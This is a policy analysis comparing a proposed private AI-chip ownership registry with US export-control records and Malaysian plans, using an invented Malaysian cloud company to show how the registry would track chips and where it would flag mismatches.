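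### How the official records compare with a private registry

The table compares these records with the private registry in Jones's plan. It uses the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act because the final text is not public.

| | Section 743.10 reports | Chip Security Act record | Malaysia's plan | Private registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not yet law | Bill expected in 2027 | Proposal |
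| Unit recorded | Shipment | Each exported chip or server | Number of GPUs per data center | Each chip |
| Countries covered | Five, for US-owned recipients | All except the US | Malaysia | Any where companies take part |
| Chips in the US | No | No | No | Yes, if owners take part |
| Rentals | Not systematically | Unclear | Possibly, through customer data | Yes |
| Resale | New report or license within the five countries | Commerce can ask the parties | Permit if US chips leave | Buyer confirms the transfer |
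| Who can read it | BIS | Commerce | Malaysian government | Public by default |
| Penalty for false entries | Fines or prison | Fines or prison | Not yet known | Loss of deposit or future supply |
| Durability | BIS can change the rule | Congress must repeal it, but Commerce can leave the record unused | Depends on the future law | Depends on members and funding |

A company that lies to BIS risks prosecution, whereas Jones's deposit would hardly deter a smuggler. But fewer people could see the official records, because the June text applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act. Those rules generally keep companies' filings from the public unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. That should make companies more willing to report, but outsiders couldn't check the records for suspicious entries.

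The main weakness of the official records is that the rules behind them may not last. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have created another set of company reports. It offered approved data center companies easier access to chips. According to Mondaq, those with the broadest approval would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The section 743.10 reports also depend on a BIS rule, so a later administration could drop them.

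An act of Congress would be harder to undo, and the Democrats who take control of both chambers in January seem unlikely to try. But the act would allow the secretary to keep the record, not require it, so the secretary could stop. A private registry wouldn't depend on elections in the same way, although it would lose much of its data if Nvidia stopped requiring its customers to take part.

None of the official records covers chips inside the United States. In 2024, BIS proposed a limited domestic record, which Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) describes as quarterly reports from American companies with computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. Colossus 2 would easily have met that threshold. The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the June text of the Chip Security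 Act expressly excludes chips in the United States.

A private registry is therefore less needed to address diversion than it was when Jones proposed it in 2024. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and Commerce keeps the optional record, a private list of newly exported chips would largely duplicate it, with weaker penalties. BIS could improve its reports more cheaply by adding a column for serial numbers.

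A private registry could still record chips in the United States, older chips that stay with the same owner, and rentals too small or too ordinary to need a license. It could also serve governments that can't read BIS's files. Malaysia now wants the names of importers, and a registry could give them to Malaysian and American officials on the same terms. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would need a shared record even more, because China has little reason to trust the Commerce Department's count of American chips. The department's record would also leave out chips in the United States.

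## Ways to combine export controls with a private registry

Governments and companies could connect a private registry to export controls in several ways. The four designs below differ mainly in who would make owners report.

| Design | Who must act | What data moves | Legal basis today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration as a license condition | BIS, exporters and buyers | Each chip's identifier, owner and site, with alerts to BIS | BIS's power to set license conditions |
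| Shared customer checks | Exporters and data centers | Answers about a data center's owners and large customers | Exporters' existing duty to check customers |
| Loss of chip supply | Chipmakers and resellers, perhaps with BIS | Names of owners with false or missing entries | Sales contracts and the Entity List |
| Neutral record for a treaty | Governments | National totals or full inventories | None until governments agree on one |

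### Registration as a condition of sale

BIS could require buyers to keep their chips on a private registry as a condition of an export license. It already attaches conditions to some licenses, a power that Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress traces to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Relying on a private body also has a precedent, since an independent laboratory must test H200s bound for China. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the laboratory can't be controlled by a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS could set similar rules for the registry.

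BIS could tie an export to approved locations, screened users and records that an auditor can check. Experts consulted for *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) thought such conditions "quite doable" for data centers abroad. But BIS can attach conditions only to sales that need a license, so a Malaysian company would have to register its chips but a German one normally wouldn't. Sales to American-owned data centers in Malaysia don't need a license either, though BIS could still ask their suppliers to include chip identifiers in the monthly reports they file.

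BIS could also reward registration with lighter controls. Burga calls the general idea "conditional export controls", restrictions that depend on how well a chip resists smuggling and misuse. The proposal used a license exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that let a company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Burga would have cut this limit to about 200 H100s in countries with a high risk of diversion, but kept the higher limit for chips with approved security features such as location verification. The chipmaker would have had to prove that the features worked. BIS would have approved each chip model once instead of reviewing every shipment, and could have withdrawn approval if someone found a way to bypass the features.

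That exact plan is no longer possible because, as Holland & Knight report, BIS removed the license exception in November 2026. Burga's conditions also concerned the chip's features, not registration. BIS could adapt the idea by giving registered Malaysian buyers a presumption of approval, or one license covering a year's purchases.

The adapted version would be riskier than the original. Burga could argue that even if every security feature failed, controls would be no looser than before. But a Malaysian company now normally needs a license for any covered chip, so a fast track would loosen controls, and a smuggler who fooled the registry would benefit.

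Burga cites a 2016 rule as a precedent for conditional controls. In it, BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if its owner encrypted it to a strict standard. The large American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise this, which shows that companies will change a product to avoid needing a license. Encryption is easier to reward than registration, though, because it protects the data whoever receives it, while a registry entry helps only if the owner keeps it accurate for years.

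### Following 10,000 chips to Malaysia

Selatan, an invented Malaysian cloud company, orders 10,000 H100s for a data center in Johor at $40,000 each, or $400 million in total. BIS grants a license on condition that Selatan registers every chip, confirms delivery within seven days, gets a signed reply from each chip within 90 days and reports any resale.

| Date | Event | Registry entry | Mismatch that would raise an alarm |
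|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A packaging plant finishes the chips | Nvidia enters 10,000 identifiers | The plant reports more chips than Nvidia entered |
| February 2027 | A Taiwanese company builds 1,250 servers | The server maker confirms 10,000 chips | The server maker confirms fewer than Nvidia sent |
| March 2027 | BIS grants the license | The registry links it to the 10,000 identifiers | Selatan named a different parent company to BIS |
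| April 2027 | The servers reach Johor | Selatan confirms delivery | Selatan misses the deadline, or declares fewer imports to Malaysia |
| July 2027 | The deadline for first replies passes | 9,970 chips have replied, and Selatan reports 30 faulty | Hundreds are silent, or reply too slowly to be in Johor |
| To April 2029 | Selatan rents out the chips | Daily replies and about 45 replacements a year | Selatan reports far more failures than its repair records show |
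| April 2029 | Selatan sells 4,000 chips to a trader in Penang | Both companies confirm the sale | The chips go silent before Selatan reports a sale, or never reply from Penang |

Until the first replies in July 2027, the registry can only compare what different companies report, which would reveal a theft in transit but not collusion.

The resale needs its own license because BIS regulates transfers within Malaysia. If Selatan applies for one, BIS can look into the trader and may notice that it has no data center. If Selatan sells the chips secretly, 4,000 of them stop replying when workers unplug the servers. A power failure would look the same at first, so the registry asks Selatan for an explanation before it alerts BIS.

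A licensed sale to a dishonest trader is harder to detect. If the trader also gets 90 days to install the chips, the chips could be in Shenzhen for most of that time before anyone noticed they were missing. A shorter deadline for used servers, perhaps three weeks, would reduce the delay, but some honest buyers would fail to meet the deadline.

The alert would give investigators 4,000 identifiers, the last owner's name and the date the chips stopped reporting. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked for roughly this kind of evidence. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said Malaysia had received no proof of tenants re-exporting chips and would need names and shipping manifests before it could act. The registry would have no manifests, but customs officers could use the date to choose which weeks of port records to search. Johari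 has also offered to tell US officials which facilities house particular GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

Selatan could break the rules without setting off any of these alarms. If it rented all 10,000 chips to a Chinese developer, every chip would still reply correctly, even though their combined TPP of about 158 million is 13 times the limit for renting to restricted-country companies. A hidden Chinese parent company would be just as hard to detect, and Malaysia might not be able to act against one. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari said he couldn't see which law to use if Megaspeed's Malaysian unit bought GPUs for its own data centers. Malaysian police have since investigated the company.

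The ownership record could also end with a legitimate sale. If Selatan sold the 4,000 chips to a company in Frankfurt, the new owner normally wouldn't need a US license, so no license condition would require it to register them. Nvidia could give the new owner a reason to register by offering repairs and software support only for registered chips.

### A shared customer check

Sellers already have to obtain records of a foreign data center's checks on its customers. Holland & Knight note that BIS's test seems to cover control as well as ownership, so a list of shareholders may not be enough.

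A registry could investigate each data center project once on behalf of every seller. Malaysia has approved 117 such projects, according to CNA. If ten suppliers each investigated all of them, they would carry out 1,170 checks and ask every operator the same questions ten times, while a shared registry would need only 117 checks.

A seller would submit the name of a data center and get back its verified parent company, the number of chips registered to it, the computing power it rents to companies from restricted countries and any unexplained discrepancies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that officials should also consider a company's senior managers, past behavior and controls on cloud access. It suggests having a trusted third party monitor exports for both BIS and the chip company. A private registry could take that role.

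Sellers could start using such a service without a new law, but they would remain responsible for their own sales. A careful seller would repeat the registry's check unless BIS said it would accept the result.

Data centers would also have to disclose information that many of them have promised to keep secret. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, calls for a secure way to report to the authorities without exposing commercial information. The registry could disclose less, such as only whether a data center rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies. A "no" would not reveal any customer's name, but it might not satisfy BIS. The registry could keep the full files for BIS to inspect, but then the US government could see who the customers are.

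Relying on one shared registry also means a shell company that fools it can get past every seller. If five sellers investigated the company separately, they might make different mistakes, and one of them might discover the Chinese parent. If data centers paid for the checks, the registry might go easy on them to keep their business, much as credit rating agencies had reason to please the banks that paid for their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

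### Cutting off supply

Chipmakers can refuse to sell to an owner whose registry entries are false or missing. They can act faster than BIS, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. A sales contract could require the buyer to keep its entries accurate and let Nvidia cancel later orders if the buyer doesn't.

BIS could support the chipmakers without waiting for an Entity List decision. National Law Review reports that BIS can require a license by telling a company that certain chips carry an unacceptable risk of going to a data center that serves restricted-country companies. Jones would also pressure governments by having sellers examine transfers to countries with weak registration laws more closely.

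The threat deters an owner more if it still wants to buy many chips. If Selatan can resell its 4,000 chips in China for $10,000 more than anyone else would pay, it gains $40 million. If it also plans to buy 20,000 newer chips and expects to earn $5,000 on each, or $100 million in all, smuggling is profitable unless the registry has at least a 40% chance of catching it. The threat wouldn't deter the Penang trader, which has no later orders to lose, so BIS would still have to screen new companies before their first purchase.

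An owner that Nvidia has cut off could also buy chips secondhand. To prevent this, resellers would have to check the same list, and many of them are small companies that Nvidia doesn't deal with.

False alarms would do more damage here than in the other designs. If chipmakers automatically cut off every data center that failed a location check, 24 of every 1,000 honest data centers would lose their supply at an error rate of 2.4%. The penalties should therefore come in steps, with time to appeal. Nvidia might first delay a delivery, then demand an inspection, and refuse further sales only if the chips were missing. Jones suggests a similar scale for national regulators, from warning letters for small companies to criminal charges for large ones that deliberately break the rules.

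Leaving the final decision to BIS would spare the chipmakers trouble under competition law, but owners would see the registry as part of American law enforcement.

### A record that rivals could share

Governments have not agreed to limit AI training, so a shared record of their chips has no legal authority behind it yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement, a plan for phasing it in and ways to locate existing chips.

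A secret project would struggle to get around a registry that covered most chips. A developer might try to avoid attention by spreading a training run over many small sites, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that this is less efficient than using one large cluster. The developer would therefore need more chips in total, and would have to smuggle or manufacture them on a large scale to keep them off the registry.

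Belfield would begin with the United States and its allies, and build up a Secure Chips Agreement in four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its transfers in a registry. They also start to share limited totals on data centers and large cloud jobs.
2. Companies document who is responsible for each chip, and inspectors audit the registry at random.
3. Members require security features on new chips. One option is to limit how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody can combine them into a large training cluster. Another is to make a training run start only after several parties have approved it cryptographically.
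4. Members stop selling advanced chips to countries that don't meet the standards of a new International AI Agency.

The last phase copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with international safeguards. Belfield argues that only a small group of governments would need to participate actively, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate chips in fewer places, so an agreement would need fewer governments.

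Phase four is a problem because it is itself an export control. Belfield accepts that it would encourage smuggling, that importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it, and that China might see it as hostile. But Belfield argues that the controls at the time cut China off completely, while the agreement would let any country back in if it could prove it was complying. That argument was stronger in 2024, because BIS now considers H200 sales to China case by case, and its published conditions don't cover how China regulates AI.

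Starting among allies makes the first phases much easier, but it may make the registry less neutral. Belfield expects the monitoring agency to leave out China at first. If China joined ten years later, it would be joining a system its rivals had designed partly to keep chips from it.

A treaty would also take time, and if it took as long as nuclear controls did, most of today's AI chips would be scrap before it was in place. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, write that the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946. President Eisenhower revived the idea seven years later, and it took another four years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and bring it into force. Belfield adds that the agency's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

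### Who gets to see the entries

When Selatan's 4,000 chips stop reporting, the registry has to decide whom to tell. If it tells BIS, American investigators can start work the same day, but then any owner who joins has to accept that the US government may see information about its chips, sites and perhaps customers. If the registry tells nobody, more foreign owners may join, but BIS learns nothing it couldn't get from its own files.

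Chinese companies have the most reason to stay out of a private registry. Tang and Tran warn that stricter customer checks increase a country's fear of espionage and encourage it to rely on its own chips. Each added layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which China depends on American technology, and the monitoring works only during that period. Some allies are wary too. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance.

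Losing the Chinese owners would not greatly weaken the registry as a way to catch smugglers, because most of them can't lawfully buy the best chips and so few would belong on it. The registry does need companies in places like Malaysia and Singapore, which already have to give BIS a lot of information to get a license. They may dislike a registry that reports to BIS, but they have little choice if they want Nvidia's chips.

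Sharing registry entries with BIS would probably make a treaty with China unworkable. If China declared its smuggled chips under their original identifiers, BIS could trace each one to the company that passed it on, so Chinese buyers would be exposing their own suppliers. Inspectors could instead give the chips new tags and agree not to ask where they came from, but BIS would then give up some of the best evidence of smuggling it could get.

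There are partial answers, each of which gives something up.

**Aggregate reporting.** The registry could publish only totals by country. Malaysia has many data centers, so its total would show roughly how much compute the country had without revealing what each company owned. In a country with one large data center, the total would reveal how much its owner had. BIS also couldn't use a total to look for 4,000 particular chips.

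**Release on a mismatch.** The registry could keep entries sealed unless chips went missing and the owner failed to explain why. In Selatan's case, BIS would receive the 4,000 relevant entries and nothing about the other 6,000 chips. This seems the best compromise for enforcement, but it depends on the registry being able to keep the other entries sealed, and a court in the country where it is based might order it to release them.

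**Shared governance.** Foreign governments and chip owners could sit on the registry's board and vote on requests for data, which would give owners more reason to trust the registry. But a government that wanted to protect a local company could delay a vote long enough for the chips to be moved across a border, which can take only days.

**Separate national registers.** Each country could keep its own records and share part of them. Jones notes that nuclear safeguards work this way, with member states maintaining the registers and passing data to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Malaysia's planned law could be the start of one such register. This system is weakest when chips cross borders. If Malaysia recorded 4,000 chips leaving for Thailand and Thailand recorded 3,000 arriving, the mismatch would go unnoticed unless someone compared the two numbers. A small international body could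 do that without seeing domestic sales, but it couldn't detect a government that falsified its own register.

It may be better to keep two records than to use one for both export controls and a later treaty. A registry for licensed chips could openly report mismatches to BIS and the local government, while the treaty would have its own inventory under rules that China had helped write. Owners would have to report some chips twice, but that is a smaller problem than a registry that neither side trusts.

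### Replacing the controls

Most people who propose a registry want it alongside export controls, so the case for replacing the controls has to draw on criticisms of them. Burga, who wants to reform the controls, argues that blanket restrictions have to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers. This costs American companies sales and encourages foreign companies to design products without American parts. Convergence Analysis adds that a registry wouldn't slow innovation by itself, because it restricts nobody.

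If a private registry replaced export controls, anyone could buy AI chips as long as they registered them, reported large rentals and accepted inspections. Chinese companies would then have a reason to join, and the United States could learn much more about their data centers than it knows now. If the goal were only to know who could train a dangerous model, this might work better than export controls, which give buyers a reason to hide.

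Allowing any chip export as long as the buyer registers would do nothing to limit China's computing power. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China in six months, and under this policy they could send them all if the buyers registered. The registry entries might be accurate, but checking them would be difficult because, as Tang and Tran point out, Chinese companies can redirect chips after import and the line between civilian and military use is blurred. Burga opposes selling restricted chips to China or Russia even with built-in security features, because a determined government might get around them.

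The registry's main sanction would be to stop an owner from buying more chips. If a US-backed registry did that to a Chinese company, it would in effect be imposing an export control, but the company would have fewer legal protections than under an official one.

It is also safer to keep the controls for now, because a government can build a registry first and loosen the controls later if the registry works. If it drops the controls first and regrets it, the chips will already be in China and will remain useful for years. Replacing the controls only in some cases carries less risk. For example, BIS could accept registration in place of individual licenses for Malaysian-owned data centers with a good record, since its concern there is diversion, not the owner.

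### Controls without a private registry

BIS could instead add identifiers to its monthly reports and, if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, keep an official record of exported chips. BIS wouldn't need to persuade anyone to join, but the record might still contain little information about owners. In Eastland's report on the defense bill, Senator Elizabeth Warren described the idea as tagging chips "so we can tell what country it goes to".

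Rewards for informants could fill part of that gap. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people 10 to 30% of the fines that BIS collects thanks to their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a fine of $252 million, which Applied Materials agreed to pay, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. An accountant could report that a Malaysian company has a secret Chinese parent, which signals from a chip can't show. But BIS could pay rewards only from fines it has collected, and a shell company with no assets may never pay its fine.

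Better official records and well-paid informants would probably do most of what a private registry could do to catch smugglers, and do it sooner, but they would be much less useful to Malaysia or for a treaty.

### Privacy, trade secrets and power

A registry of large owners holds data about companies, so it poses little threat to individuals. A registry of rentals is more intrusive. Tang and Tran report a concern that a customer could split a large job among about ten clusters, which might force regulators to set their threshold ten times lower. With the current US limit of 12 million TPP, regulators would then have to watch anyone who rented about 76 H100s, as some universities and startups do. Cloud providers might also have to compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts to connect the separate rentals. The best reply is that ordinary research uses far less compute than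 training a leading model, so a well-chosen threshold would spare most users. A registry could also record only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates, and leave any closer look to court-approved investigations.

Companies worry more about trade secrets. A competitor could learn a great deal about Meta's plans from the number and location of its chips. This kind of objection can be powerful. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing secrets. The registry could publish its data late or only as totals, and inspectors could check randomly chosen racks without examining the work on them. These measures should answer most of the objection, but they would mean giving up Jones's idea of a fully public registry.

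Bernabei and colleagues ask how companies could trust whoever does the checking, and point to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into it, so no court settled whether the government could have forced Apple to help. A registry could reduce this worry by collecting little data, since it can't hand over data it doesn't have.

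The registry operator's power is harder to deal with. If Nvidia sold only to registered owners, the operator could put a cloud company out of business by suspending its account. A hostile government, a large competitor or Nvidia itself might try to influence decisions about suspensions.

BIS and Nvidia already have this power and use it with little outside scrutiny, as defenders of a registry can fairly point out. That is a reason to limit the power rather than give it to a third organization. A safer registry would keep records and report mismatches, and leave any decision to cut off a company to a public authority whose rulings the company could challenge in court. BIS licensing decisions are hard to challenge under American law, so Congress would probably have to create that right of appeal.
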